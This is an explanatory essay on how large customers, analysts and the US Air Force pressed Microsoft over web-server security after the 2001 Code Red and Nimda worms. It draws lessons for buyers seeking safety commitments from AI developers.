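# How corporate and government customers press software and AI companies on safety

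## How can customers push a technology company toward safer products?

Buyer pressure is any attempt by customers, or their advisers, to use purchasing decisions to change a supplier's product or conduct. An individual who dislikes a program can do little more than stop using it. Banks, hospitals, manufacturers and government agencies can do more, because they sign large contracts and employ people to judge what they buy. In 2001 such customers clashed with Microsoft over the security of its web server software. Customers now raise similar questions with AI developers, the companies that train and sell large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A customer has no legal power over a supplier's design decisions beyond what the contract says, but it has some influence over the product because the supplier wants its money.

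### Exit, voice and a third route

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of a dissatisfied customer's options in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a product gets worse, the customer can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit lowers revenue, which prompts managers to look for the reason but gives them little information about it. A customer who complains can identify the fault, but complaining takes time, and managers can ignore it.

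Managers listen harder to complaints, which Hirschman called voice, when they think the customer could leave, which he called exit. But exit can also weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality tend to leave first, and their complaints would have been the most effective. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which competed with trucks for long-distance freight. The shippers who most minded bad service moved to trucks, so the railway lost its sharpest critics. Public money covered the lost revenue, and the service stayed bad. Hirschman thought a supplier recovers best when it has both alert customers, whose departure warns it of a problem, and inert ones, whose payments keep it in business while it fixes the problem. Loyalty keeps some alert customers from leaving before they have tried complaining.

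Customers often leave a technology supplier only in part. A company can stop using a supplier's web server but keep using its operating system. A bank that uses one developer's AI model for customer service and another's for programming can move work between the two without ending either contract. Leaving in part hurts the supplier less than leaving entirely, but it is easier to do and therefore easier to threaten.

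Buyers can also push for safety through organizations that influence other buyers. An analyst firm such as Gartner advises many companies on what technology to buy, so one recommendation can alter many purchases. A large customer can have a similar effect, because once a supplier has built a safeguard for its biggest account, offering it to everyone else usually costs little. Large purchases can also pay for expertise that smaller buyers lack. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a paper on AI assessment in the Global South, recommends that governments demand independent evaluation and incident reporting when they buy AI, partly because each big purchase then creates work for local evaluators. It adds that purchasing requirements survive changes of government better than separate AI laws do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect that businesses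 would have a financial reason to prefer independently audited models if they knew which AI losses their insurance didn't cover.

### From a complaint to a changed product

Customer pressure usually changes a product only if the customer notices a risk, can tell safer suppliers from less safe ones, and makes a demand that the supplier finds credible. The supplier must then conclude that complying costs less than losing the business.

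People rarely complain about a break-in they haven't discovered, and software break-ins can be hard to notice. A web server, the program that sends web pages to whoever requests them, has to accept messages from strangers, and a flaw in how it handles them can let a stranger take control of the machine. A worm is a program that exploits such a flaw by itself. It breaks into one machine, installs a copy there and searches for the next, without anyone opening a file or clicking on anything. In July 2001, a worm called Code Red spread through Microsoft's web server software. In *Government and Industry Groups Warn “Code Red” Internet Worm Ready for Serious Strike* (2001), Microsoft and several government and industry bodies warned that most administrators and users would not even know the worm had compromised their systems.

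A customer that sees the risk also needs to know whether another supplier would be any better, which is hard for AI buyers to judge. Brundage and colleagues write that there is no way to confirm with confidence that AI companies' safety and security claims are accurate. Most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, but many of the details that matter are confidential, often for good reason, and take an expert to interpret. Brundage and colleagues propose using auditors who have access to non-public information. Until customers can tell careful developers from careless ones, a developer that spends heavily on safety may win no more business than a competitor that only advertises it.

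A customer's demand must also be specific enough to test. A supplier asked for "responsible AI" doesn't learn what to build, and the customer has nothing to check on delivery. Both sides can test a requirement that software never send a payment without an employee's approval. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) finds that public bodies could do better at this. They rely mainly on purchasing to set requirements and govern their suppliers, but when they address the interaction between people and an AI system at all, they let the supplier decide how the system should act. The paper proposes a list of interaction requirements that a public buyer could specify and evaluate. A supplier will still discount a precise demand if it knows that the customer has no alternative or would need years to switch.

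A supplier that cares only about profit makes a change that a customer requests when *C* < *pL*, where *C* is the cost of the change, including any delay to other features, *L* is the profit the supplier would lose if the customer left, and *p* is the supplier's estimate of the chance that the customer would leave. Suppose the change costs $5 million, and one customer brings in $10 million of profit and has a 20 percent chance of leaving over the issue. The expected loss is $2 million, so the supplier does nothing. If three such customers demand the same change, the expected loss rises to $6 million, but the cost stays at about $5 million because a software company writes the code once, so the supplier makes the change. This is why advisers and joint demands help, and why scattered requests for different safeguards achieve so little, because each safeguard has its own cost.

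The inequality leaves out cheaper ways the supplier may keep the customer, such as a discount, a promise, or a special version of the product that no one else receives. Some developers also have little to lose. Brundage and colleagues point out that certain leading AI companies do not prioritize business customers, and that some, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., do not prioritize releasing products at all. Others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners, and Brundage and colleagues doubt how much the market can discipline companies in a young industry where profits may be years away.

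When a supplier gives in to pressure and improves its product, customers who must install the improvement themselves are no safer until they do. Robert Dacey of the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, testified in *Effective Patch Management is Critical to Mitigating Software Vulnerabilities* that organizations often failed to apply available patches quickly or correctly. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) explain in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* that patching requires scheduled downtime and risks more if something goes wrong, so an organization may wait for a planned outage or test the patch first. Customers with hundreds of machines to patch therefore have a reason to demand software with fewer flaws to begin with, as well as faster repairs.

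AI services have less of this problem, since a developer that runs its model on its own computers can change the model for every customer at once. But customers may not know what has changed, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. A customer that has obtained a safeguard therefore has to keep checking that it is still there.

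### Security and AI safety

A safer product needs both security and AI safety, but customers often ask for only one. Security means protecting a system and its data against attackers. AI safety means preventing harm from what an AI system does or helps people do, whether or not an attacker is involved. For example, if a hospital buys an AI system to advise its doctors, the theft of patient records from the system would be a security failure, while a wrong dose recommended without any attack would be an AI safety failure. The hospital could have convincing evidence that the records are protected from theft but no evidence that the recommended doses are right.

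Researchers disagree about where AI safety ends and security begins. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish them by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, which the receiver can recalculate to detect accidental errors. A checksum is useless against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can calculate a new one. Protecting against deliberate changes requires cryptography and a secret key. Tools for one problem may do nothing for the other, so a customer who demands the wrong tool may get it and still be unprotected.

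Misuse is harder to classify. A paying user might ask an AI model to help write a program for breaking into other people's computers. The model may then contribute to serious harm even though the user has not stolen it or tampered with it, and the developer's own defenses are intact. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* counts such malicious use as a safety issue, which is a broader definition than their own. The broader definition is better suited to studying customers, because a purchaser's security requirements may not cover what the model will do for its own users.

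Security and safety still overlap in practice. Lin and colleagues give the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a language model instructions that override its intended behavior. The attack breaches security, and it may also cause a safety failure if the model gives dangerous advice or writes malicious code. Pressure for better security can therefore make an AI system safer, but it does not address every risk. Information security is one of four groups of risk that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine. The others are deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the system, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Much buyer pressure understandably concerns security alone, because the customer's own data is at stake and companies have been asking suppliers about security for decades. Customers have fewer established requirements to cite on safety, since existing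 AI regulations mostly require developers to have a policy and contain few substantive standards.

### Harm to the customer and harm to outsiders

Customers have an obvious reason to press for protection against their own losses, but a much weaker reason to pay to protect strangers. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Brundage and colleagues cite unpriced externalities as one reason market forces may be too weak to produce safe AI.

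The Code Red worm harmed both the owners of infected systems and other internet users. Keith Rhodes, the GAO's chief technologist, told Congress a month later that the worm had infected more than 250,000 systems in nine hours on July 19 (Rhodes, 2001, *Code Red, Code Red II, and SirCam Attacks Highlight Need for Proactive Measures*). Owners had to clean and patch their systems. Every infected machine also flooded the internet with probes in search of new victims, which slowed it by 40 percent that day, according to the joint warning on Microsoft's site. People who had never bought Microsoft's web server waited longer for pages, and some lost their connections. Owners whose infected servers still seemed to work had little private reason to fix them quickly.

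In that case, many of the outsiders were also Microsoft customers in some other way, so they could complain as customers. Victims of AI misuse may have no such connection. *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article by the German technology publisher Heise, mentions among the risks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* intimate images made with AI without the subject's consent. The customer wants the harmful output, and the person pictured has no contract to cancel. If anything, this customer would take their business to a supplier with weaker restrictions. A customer may still care about harm to outsiders if it could lead to lawsuits or bad publicity, or if the customer is a public body with a duty to people beyond its own staff.

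### How the US government buys technology

The federal government, the largest public customer in the United States, divides control over its purchases among several offices. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues memoranda that federal agencies must follow. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) examines one from December 2025, which told agencies how to apply an executive order of that July on ideological bias in AI. An OMB memorandum doesn't bind the companies that sell to agencies until they sign a contract with a clause containing its requirements. If a company then breaks the clause, the government has remedies such as ending the contract. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, so one GSA clause can reach purchases across the government. Before a system goes into service, an agency official must also review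 the evidence on its security, authorize its use and accept any remaining risk. The standards for that review come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which, as Souppaya and Scarfone explain, sets minimum requirements for federal information systems. Those requirements apply to national security systems only if the officials responsible for such systems approve.

A government purchasing rule reaches fewer companies than a law does, because a company can avoid it by not selling to the government. Brundage and colleagues see purchasing rules as a possible middle course between an industry-wide mandate and inaction. They recommend that governments require an independent audit before buying advanced AI for fields such as health and defense. They do not expect even strong purchasing rules to address all the risks, since some leading developers don't sell to government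 agencies.

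## What did customers, analysts and the US government demand of Microsoft in 2001 and 2002?

Several parties pressed Microsoft over security in 2001 and 2002. A small insurer raised its prices for Microsoft users in May 2001. In September, after two destructive worms, the analyst firm Gartner told some of its clients to look for an alternative to Microsoft's web server. By March 2002, the chief information officer of the US Air Force had warned Microsoft that it could lose his business.

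### An insurer's surcharge

J.S. Wurzler Underwriting Managers, a Michigan company with eight employees, sold insurance against hacking. In May 2001 it began charging clients 5 to 15 percent more if they used Windows NT, Microsoft's server operating system, in their internet operations, according to eWeek's *Insurer Considers Microsoft NT High-Risk* (2001). The founder, John Wurzler, based the increase on 400 security assessments of small and midsize businesses. Clients with Windows NT lost more working time to hackers, but he attributed much of the difference to staff. Administrators of open-source systems tended to be better trained and to stay longer, while companies using Windows could lose more than a third of their administrators in a year and often left patches uninstalled.

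Shortly before the Code Red worm struck in July, Wurzler decided to extend the surcharge to users of Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's web server program. eWeek's *Insurer* (2001) adds that clients could get a lower rate by showing that their administrators followed good practice. Wurzler was thus asking his clients to maintain their servers better, and he made no direct demand of Microsoft. The surcharge was also small. He said that cover for revenue lost to hacking cost about $4,000 a year per $1 million insured, so 15 percent came to $600. Even the 25 percent in LinuxSecurity's *25% Insurance Premium Increase For Windows NT Users Due To Security Flaws* would have added only $1,000, and few companies would replace their servers to save that.

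Two big firms, the insurer American International Group and the broker Aon, did not follow Wurzler in raising rates for Windows NT. Emily Freeman of the broker Marsh told eWeek that there were not yet any actuarial tables, the records of past claims that insurers use to set prices, to justify different rates. Russ Cooper, who edited a website on Windows NT security, thought Wurzler had it backwards, because Microsoft's servers were easier to maintain with all its patches published in one place. Premiums did rise widely that autumn. eWeek's *Insurance Rates Rising* (2001) attributes this to losses from the September 11 attacks, the worms, poor investment returns and several large technology lawsuits. But an increase for every customer gives nobody a reason to prefer another supplier's software.

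### How Code Red and Nimda spread

Code Red exploited a buffer overflow in IIS. A program with this flaw sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an incoming message but does not check the message's length. An overlong message then spills into neighboring memory, where an attacker can plant instructions for the machine to run. Microsoft had issued a patch in June 2001, but as The Economist's *How to worry wisely* (2002) points out, companies like Microsoft released patches so often that many administrators could not keep up.

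CAIDA (2001), a San Diego group that measures internet traffic, counted more than 359,000 computers infected in less than 14 hours on July 19, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. Infected machines spread the worm by trying internet addresses at random. CAIDA attributes the speed to a small change in the worm's code. In the first version, every copy worked through the same list of addresses, so copies kept trying machines that others had already tried. The July 19 version gave each copy its own list.

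Code Red disrupted government customers directly. Rhodes told Congress that the White House had to change the numerical address of its website, which the worm was programmed to flood with traffic. The Defense Department briefly shut down its public sites, and a Treasury service disconnected itself from the internet. A second worm, Code Red II, entered through the same flaw and left a back door, a hidden way in for later attackers. Installing the patch and restarting the machine removed Code Red, but after Code Red II the owner had to erase the disk and reinstall everything.

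Nimda appeared on September 18. *CERT Advisory CA-2001-26 Nimda Worm* (2001), from the computer emergency center at Carnegie Mellon University, lists five ways it spread. It traveled by email, through shared network folders, and through web pages on infected servers. It also attacked IIS servers through another known flaw and through back doors left by Code Red II and an earlier worm. Half the time it chose addresses close to that of the infected machine, so if an employee opened an infected email, the worm could go on to attack the company's own servers. Patches already existed for the IIS flaws it used. A company that had not properly cleaned up after the summer's attacks could therefore be infected again in September.

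### What the worms cost

The usual damage figures come from one research firm, Computer Economics. Its *Malicious Code Attacks Had $13.2 Billion Economic Impact in 2001* (2002) puts the worldwide cost of Code Red and its variants at $2.62 billion and that of Nimda at $635 million. About $1.1 billion of the Code Red total was for cleaning infected servers and $1.5 billion was for downtime and lost productivity, according to Computerworld Australia's *Battling the Code Red worm*.

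These cost estimates are weak. Leyden (2002) describes the method in *Lies, damned lies and anti-virus statistics*. Computer Economics consulted antivirus companies, governments and large firms, estimated how many machines a worm had infected, and applied a standard cost for cleaning and lost work. Antivirus specialists replied that most victims did not know their own losses, so an outsider could hardly know them. Michael Erbschloe, vice president of research at Computer Economics, insisted that the total was accurate but would not say how accurate.

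Later reviewers could not establish the total either. In a study for Congress, *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*, Cashell, Jackson and colleagues (2004) note that outsiders could not check the firm's model because it was proprietary. They also list a later Computer Economics estimate of $1.5 billion for Nimda, more than double the first. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, found nine estimates for Code Red, all between $2 billion and $2.75 billion, but warns that such agreement may only mean that publications repeated one source. The cleanup was clearly expensive, but nobody knows the total to within a billion dollars. Individual customers could, however, count the hours their own staff had spent, and Gartner based its case on costs of that kind.

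### Gartner's advice on IIS

On September 19, the day after Nimda appeared, John Pescatore, Gartner's research director for internet security, published a note recommending that companies hit by both Code Red and Nimda "immediately investigate alternatives to IIS." Press accounts made this advice broader and harsher. For example, Buckley's *Microsoft unplugged* says Gartner told organizations in general to put off buying IIS and to remove the copies they had.

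Pescatore limited his advice to companies hit by both Code Red and Nimda because he was judging their ability to keep IIS secure as well as Microsoft's product. In eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*, he argued that Code Red had received so much publicity that every business should have taken it as a warning, and that a company that still fell to Nimda had shown it could not keep up with the security problems of IIS.

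His main argument concerned total cost of ownership, which is a product's price plus the cost of keeping it running. Businesses had to install every Microsoft security patch on every IIS server, and new patches came out "almost weekly," as he put it in *Another worm, more patches* (CNET, 2001). Suppose a company has 50 servers and 40 patches a year, and installing each patch on one server takes $50 of staff time. Patching then costs about $100,000 a year. If a rival product needed a quarter as many patches, the company would save $75,000 a year and recover the cost of a $250,000 move in a little over three years. A company that had also lost days of work to each worm would recover it sooner.

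Pescatore named two alternatives, Apache, an open-source server, and iPlanet, a product of Sun and Netscape. He granted that both had needed some patches, but said they had much better security records and that most virus and worm writers were not attacking them. The second advantage is less durable, since it could shrink if enough companies switched and attackers followed them.

Gartner expected attacks to continue until Microsoft released a "completely rewritten, thoroughly and publicly tested" IIS, according to the note quoted in Bekker's *Gartner*, and did not expect that before the end of 2002. The Register's *Ditch Microsoft IIS now, says Gartner* reported that the note also advised companies to hold off on products in Microsoft's new .NET line that depended on IIS until the rewrite was done. This advice threatened future sales as well as Microsoft's existing business, at a time when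 the company was trying to win customers for .NET. The Register thought firms like Gartner had enormous influence on company boards' strategic decisions.

### Microsoft's answer and the critics

Microsoft's spokesman, Jim Desler, called the recommendation extreme. He told eWeek that it would push customers toward a more costly alternative, that IIS was as secure as competing products, and that security problems affected the whole industry. He argued that a company's response to vulnerabilities was what mattered, and that customers who had installed all the recommended patches had not suffered from Nimda.

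Several outsiders agreed with much of this. In ZDNet's *Microsoft IIS miscast as network villain*, a columnist compared Gartner's advice to telling someone who slips on the ice every winter to move to San Francisco, when a little salt would do. He argued that switching would be extremely costly and would not address the real cause. Patches had been available long before either worm, so he reasoned that the victims had lacked awareness, training or staff, and would have the same problem on any platform. Cherry (2001), in *Abandon IIS?*, warned that changing web servers or operating systems could cost a lot without guaranteeing better security, though he also thought the IIS code showed sloppy programming. On a mailing list for computer professionals, Walden (2001), in *Gartner Group*, objected that a company that dropped IIS would do nothing about the unpatched servers that other people ran.

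The critics were right that timely patching would have stopped most of the damage to servers. But they placed much of the responsibility on administrators, and Microsoft's own experience weakens their argument, because Code Red had infected Microsoft too. Desler conceded to eWeek in August that the company had been very good at patching its own systems but not perfect. If the company that made the software and its patches could not keep all its machines up to date, a hospital or a manufacturer was unlikely to do better. The critics also didn't answer Pescatore's main point, since a customer who patches everything on time pays the full cost of patching.

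Fenwick & West, a law firm in Palo Alto, had made its own plans to move from IIS to Apache on the Linux operating system, even though it had installed the right patches and escaped Nimda. Its chief technology officer, Matt Kesner, said in CNN's *Microsoft stands by IIS despite Gartner recommendation* that the constant effort to keep IIS secure was not worth it and that Apache on Linux was cheaper to run. By October 1, a firm near Toronto was citing Gartner's note to advertise help with the move to Apache, as Starnix's *Toronto Firm Eases Web-Security Migration* (2001) shows.

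There was no general move away from IIS, at least not quickly. Netcraft (2001), which surveys the software behind the world's websites, found that Microsoft's share rose from 27.46 percent in September to 28.99 percent in October, while Apache's fell from 59.51 to 56.89 percent. But one month is too short for a large company to move its web applications, and a count of all sites gives a hobbyist's page the same weight as a bank's. This equal weighting is a serious problem here because Buckley reports that IIS ran about a quarter of all web servers but over half of those using the encryption that protects online payments. Microsoft therefore depended on the sort of customer that read Gartner, and the survey could not show what those customers were planning.

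Corporate technology managers had become more worried about security. The Economist cites a Morgan Stanley survey, taken after the September 11 attacks, in which security software rose from fifth place or lower to first among their priorities. The worms, the attacks and new rules on medical and financial data all contributed to this change. Most companies still spent less than 3 percent of their technology budgets on security, which suggests that many of them would not have paid much more for a safer product.

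### The Air Force's warning

John Gilligan became chief information officer of the Air Force in November 2001, controlling a technology budget of $6 billion a year. In an interview for *Air Force seeks better security from Microsoft* (Acohido, 2002), published in USA Today on March 10, he said he had met senior Microsoft executives and told them that the Air Force was "raising the bar" for secure software. He said suppliers with better solutions would get the business because the Air Force could not accept the exposure. He had said similar things to Cisco Systems executives and at industry meetings, but most often to Microsoft, the Air Force's biggest supplier, which he wanted to set an example.

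Gilligan wanted suppliers to change how they made software. He complained that they had long delivered fairly low-quality products, assuming customers would accept repairs later. He said a new company policy would not be enough without "very specific and significant investments" in that change. Bill Gates had already made security Microsoft's first priority in January. Steve Lipner, the company's director of security assurance, replied to the Air Force's complaint with "Message received."

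Gilligan's threat was weaker than his $6 billion budget suggests. The budget covered all the technology he controlled, and Acohido does not say how much of it went to Microsoft. The Air Force ran its email on Microsoft's Exchange software and could not have replaced its biggest supplier quickly. In the interview, Gilligan named no deadline and no replacement. Still, he could make new purchases elsewhere without removing what the Air Force already had, and a public warning from so large a customer might encourage others to make the same demand.

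### The House hearing of March 8, 2002

Two days before the interview appeared, Gilligan had testified at Fort Carson, Colorado, to a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee. According to the transcript in the committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003* (2002), he made much the same complaint without naming a company. He called the poor quality of commercial software "the single biggest vulnerability that we have" and said that finding and fixing errors after delivery was becoming increasingly expensive. He also agreed with Microsoft's defenders that the Air Force was itself too slow to patch known flaws, which he considered a management problem.

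Gilligan told the subcommittee that the government still needed standards for measuring software, so that both sides would know when a supplier had failed to meet expectations. Linton Wells, a senior Defense Department official, described a partial solution. Starting that summer, commercial products in the department's secure systems would need certification through the National Information Assurance Partnership, a program that NIST ran with the National Security Agency. Wells called this a "significantly larger lever" than the department had had before. He added that products from several companies and countries had already passed the evaluation, so the department could buy from other suppliers.

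Mary Ann Davidson, chief security officer of Oracle, doubted that officials would enforce the new policy requiring independent evaluations. Earlier federal purchases had also required them, but suppliers had obtained waivers. She said that one intelligence agency had opted out of the new policy, and that companies without any evaluated product were bidding for the armed forces' new personnel system. In her account, suppliers skipped evaluations because the government was not serious about them, and the government was not serious because too few suppliers had done them. She wanted the government to end waivers and extend the rule to every federal system.

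Davidson had an interest in the outcome. Oracle competed with Microsoft and had paid for 14 evaluations, which she said cost about $1 million each, or $500,000 plus two employees. A strict rule would have turned that expense into an advantage over rivals. But she also argued that an evaluation could pay for itself without a sale if it prevented a single serious flaw. One flaw had once forced Oracle to issue 78 patches for different versions of its product, at a cost of about $1 million.

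Robert Mines of Entercept, a smaller company that sold server protection, was less sure that certification would give the government what it wanted. He said most start-ups could not pay a million dollars or wait nine to twelve months, so a strict rule might shut out the newest defenses. He also pointed out that an evaluation checked whether a product did what its maker claimed, while sophisticated attackers used techniques that no list of security features would describe. Davidson answered that most new attacks came through new technologies. Earlier in the hearing, she had said that evaluators did find vulnerabilities and that suppliers had to fix them before receiving a certificate. Neither had a study to cite. Cisco, which had agreed to testify, withdrew the day before the hearing without giving the subcommittee a reason.

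The witnesses also disagreed about which customers could get the industry to improve security. Davidson thought only the federal government was big enough to change the market by insisting on security whenever it bought. Mines expected private customers to apply more of the pressure, although he thought the government's needs were stricter. Lieutenant General Peter Cuviello, the Army's chief information officer, said that banks and insurers were "really getting paranoid about their information" and would help drive suppliers to improve, but he didn't name a bank or describe any demand that one had made. Wells said that lower insurance premiums and the fear of lawsuits might persuade companies to guard against ordinary break-ins, but that companies had no such incentive to pay for protection against an attack by a hostile state.

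## How much of Microsoft's security effort was due to its customers?

When USA Today published the Air Force's warning in March 2002, Microsoft had already paused new work on Windows for more than a month to look for security flaws, so the warning cannot have caused the effort. Earlier complaints might have, but some of Microsoft's engineers had been working on the problem since before the worms, and executives seem to have approved the pause before Bill Gates made security the company's top priority.

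### From a small team to a company-wide order

Microsoft set up a team called the Secure Windows Initiative in early 2000, according to Steve Lipner, who later answered the Air Force's complaint (Stevenson, *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*). The team taught product groups to find and remove flaws in ordinary code, rather than building security features such as encryption. *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000), which also mentions events of 2001, reports that the team trained more than 3,000 people in a year. In a collection that Microsoft published 20 years after Gates's memo, Michael Howard, who worked on the team, recalled that the training went well but could not be scaled up to a company of Microsoft's size.

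Microsoft's product groups, however, often resisted fixing flaws, according to Christopher Budd, who joined the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reported flaws, in April 2001. In BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), he recalls that his colleagues kept a list of the usual excuses. One was that nobody had found the flaw so far, so nobody would. By contrast, Lipner had said in Frontline's *steven b. lipner*, an interview from about 2000, that any known vulnerability would have stopped the release of Windows 2000. But Scott Charney, later the company's chief security strategist, conceded in eWeek's *Microsoft Security* that Microsoft had not commonly delayed products over security.

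Code Red and Nimda pushed Budd's team close to collapse. Cherry (2001) reports in *Get Secure, Stay Secure* that in the two weeks or so after Gartner's note, the Windows Division reviewed its security tools, held conference calls with key customers around the world and announced the Strategic Technology Protection Program. The program gave administrators tools to lock down IIS, check their systems for weaknesses and distribute patches. Cherry also noticed that Microsoft, which had seemed to regard itself as just the largest target, with no greater duty than its competitors, now accepted a special obligation to its customers and the internet.

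In October, engineers responsible for the security of .NET, Microsoft's new software for building internet services, asked Howard to look at some flaws they had found. The flaws were serious enough that the team paused development, trained everyone and searched for more. Howard calls this the .NET Security Stand Down. Lipner says it took place in November and December and involved between one and two thousand people. His group then planned the same exercise for Windows, with almost 9,000 people, and he says senior managers approved the plan in December.

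That month Howard also spent two hours explaining security flaws to Gates and gave him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which he had written with his colleague David LeBlanc. Soon afterwards Craig Mundie, an executive who reported to Gates, presented a plan covering security, privacy, reliability and business practices. Gates announced it to all employees in a memo on January 15, 2002, under the name Trustworthy Computing. In the memo, which The Register printed in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), he told them to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted.

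The Windows security push began two weeks later. In the last week of January, about four people trained 8,500 employees in ten sessions, in a room that held about 950. On February 1 everyone stopped other work and started on threat models, which set out how an attacker might reach each part of the product, how much damage could follow and whether a defense existed. They then reviewed code, attacked their own software and changed designs, for instance by switching off features that most customers did not need. Individual developers had to sign off on every file, so that the company could ask how any flaw found later had got through.

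By the end of March the Windows teams knew what they had to change. Between then and July, the groups responsible for SQL Server, Exchange, Office and other products held similar pushes. In MCPmag's *Microsoft Exec* (2002), Lipner said the Windows push took 1,400 to 1,500 work years of labor in two months. A finance executive had estimated the cost at about $100 million, which Lipner thought was on the low side.

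Lipner's accounts differ on when Microsoft decided to halt work on Windows. TechSpective, drawing on interviews with him and his colleagues more than a decade later, places the decision after the memo. His 2002 interview is probably more reliable, since he gave it within a year of the events and described them month by month. If that earlier account is right, Gates publicly backed a stoppage that some executives had already accepted. The memo still made a large difference. Lipner said that the work would not have reached every development group without the wider initiative, and Budd recalled that the memo ended the resistance from product groups.

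### When did the Air Force complain to Microsoft?

John Gilligan was asking for safer software before the memo. Route Fifty's *Gilligan urges agencies to push for safer software* (2001) reports that in October 2001, when he was still the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, he said publicly that government agencies should demand more secure products and be willing to pay for them. But he was addressing the whole industry, and his private meetings with Microsoft are harder to date.

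Acohido wrote that Gates had been reacting to criticism "from the Air Force and others," which implies that at least some complaints came first. But Acohido gave no dates for the meetings. Nextgov's *Lessons From A Software Revolution* (2010) reports that Gilligan discovered in 2002 that the Air Force was spending more on cleaning up after flaws in Microsoft's software than on buying it. In SC Media's *how to cut patchwork and save a cool 100m*, apparently from early 2005, Gilligan recalled raising those costs with Microsoft "a little over three years ago." That could mean December 2001 or January 2002, so he could have raised them before or after the memo.

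The .NET team had either stopped work or was about to when Gilligan became chief information officer. If he met Microsoft's executives before the memo, he could have strengthened the case for it, but he was not the first to make that case.

### What insiders said about customers

In March 2002, Lipner credited customers for the security push. "This is what our customers expect and demand," he told Acohido. But he was responding to a public threat from the Air Force, which gave Microsoft a strong reason to say it had listened. When Stevenson interviewed him that September, Lipner began his explanation with the worms. He said the Strategic Technology Protection Program had been a short-term response, after which he and his colleagues asked how they could get ahead of the problem. Their answer led in large part to the memo.

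Howard mentions customers only briefly, noting that the worms led some of them to rethink their use of IIS. He says more about his book, the flaws in .NET and Mundie's plan. But he was an engineer, and until December he knew only that Mundie was working on "something." He may not have heard what large customers were telling senior executives, so his account is weak evidence that customers' complaints were unimportant.

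Craig Fiebig, who ran Microsoft's security business unit, made the strongest claim for customers' influence in an interview that Microsoft (2003) published on the memo's first anniversary. He said the process had begun "long before" the memo, with executives traveling to meet customers, and that they had spoken to thousands. Microsoft was describing its own attentiveness, however, and some of those conversations clearly took place after the January 2002 memo. Fiebig is more informative about what customers wanted. He said they consistently chose better patches and clearer notice of them when asked which security problem Microsoft should tackle first.

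Customers wanted their existing software to be easier to repair, which is different from asking a supplier to stop development for two months. Some of their requests worked against security. Microsoft decided to ship its next version of IIS switched off, so that attackers could not reach it on machines that did not need it. In the same interview, Charney recalled that one chief information officer had asked him for a tool to turn everything on automatically. Customers could convince Microsoft that it had a problem, but engineers decided much of what to do about it.

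Complaints had also achieved little for years. Dan Kusnetzky of the research firm IDC said that users had been complaining loudly for quite some time and that he was surprised Microsoft was only then hearing them (Swoyer, 2002, *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*). Lipner told Frontline that at a previous employer he had spent years and millions of dollars building a system as secure as the Defense Department knew how to make, then canceled it because nobody wanted to buy it. A supplier with that experience would probably wait for evidence that security affected purchases before acting on complaints.

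### Did customers leave IIS?

Gartner's advice gave Microsoft reason to fear losing customers, but few left in the following months. Netcraft measured IIS's share of all websites and its share of active websites, which exclude placeholder pages for unused domain names.

| Survey | IIS share of all sites | IIS share of active sites |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | 27.46% | about 30% |
| October 2001 | 28.99% | 28.49% |
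| November 2001 | 29.74% | 26.40% |
| December 2001 | 30.75% | 26.62% |
| October 2002 | 28.89% | – |
| October 2003 | 23.46% | – |

The figures come from Netcraft's surveys and from reports of them in MCPmag's *Netcraft No Flight from IIS Yet* (2001), InternetNews (2002) and InternetNews' *October 2003 Netcraft Survey Highlights* (2003). Netcraft (2001) attributed November's drop among active sites, which looks like a response to Gartner, mainly to Homestead, one company that hosted free web pages and had shut many users out in the hope that they would pay. Netcraft traced the rise among all sites mostly to gains at a few large hosts.

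Bekker (2001) reports in *Netcraft on IIS* that 131,417 sites moved from Microsoft's IIS web server to other servers in October, most of them to Apache. They included the websites of the National Basketball Association and the bookseller Fatbrain. This was a real reaction, but it involved about 1.4 percent of the 9.6 million sites then running IIS. Sites also moved to IIS, including the British royal family's, which switched from Linux the same month.

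Many customers repaired their servers instead. In June 2001, Netcraft found that more than 60 percent of the encrypted IIS sites it tested were vulnerable. The proportion fell sharply after Code Red and the release of a Microsoft patch that fixed several old flaws at once. In October, about one in ten e-commerce sites still had a back door.

IIS's share fell by more than five percentage points between October 2002 and October 2003 because Apache grew faster. But the number of sites using IIS was still higher than two years earlier, having risen from 9.6 million in October 2001 to 10.3 million, so no mass departure forced Microsoft to act. Customer pressure could still have played a part, because Microsoft could not have known in the autumn of 2001 how many customers would follow Gartner's advice, and its quick response may have persuaded some of them to stay.

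### Slammer, Blaster and lost sales

At first, the memo did little to protect customers. On January 25, 2003, ten days after the memo's first anniversary, a worm called Slammer attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software. It infected tens of thousands of machines within minutes, even though a patch had been available for months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software*. Another worm, Blaster, followed that summer, and Budd considered both more damaging than the worms of 2001.

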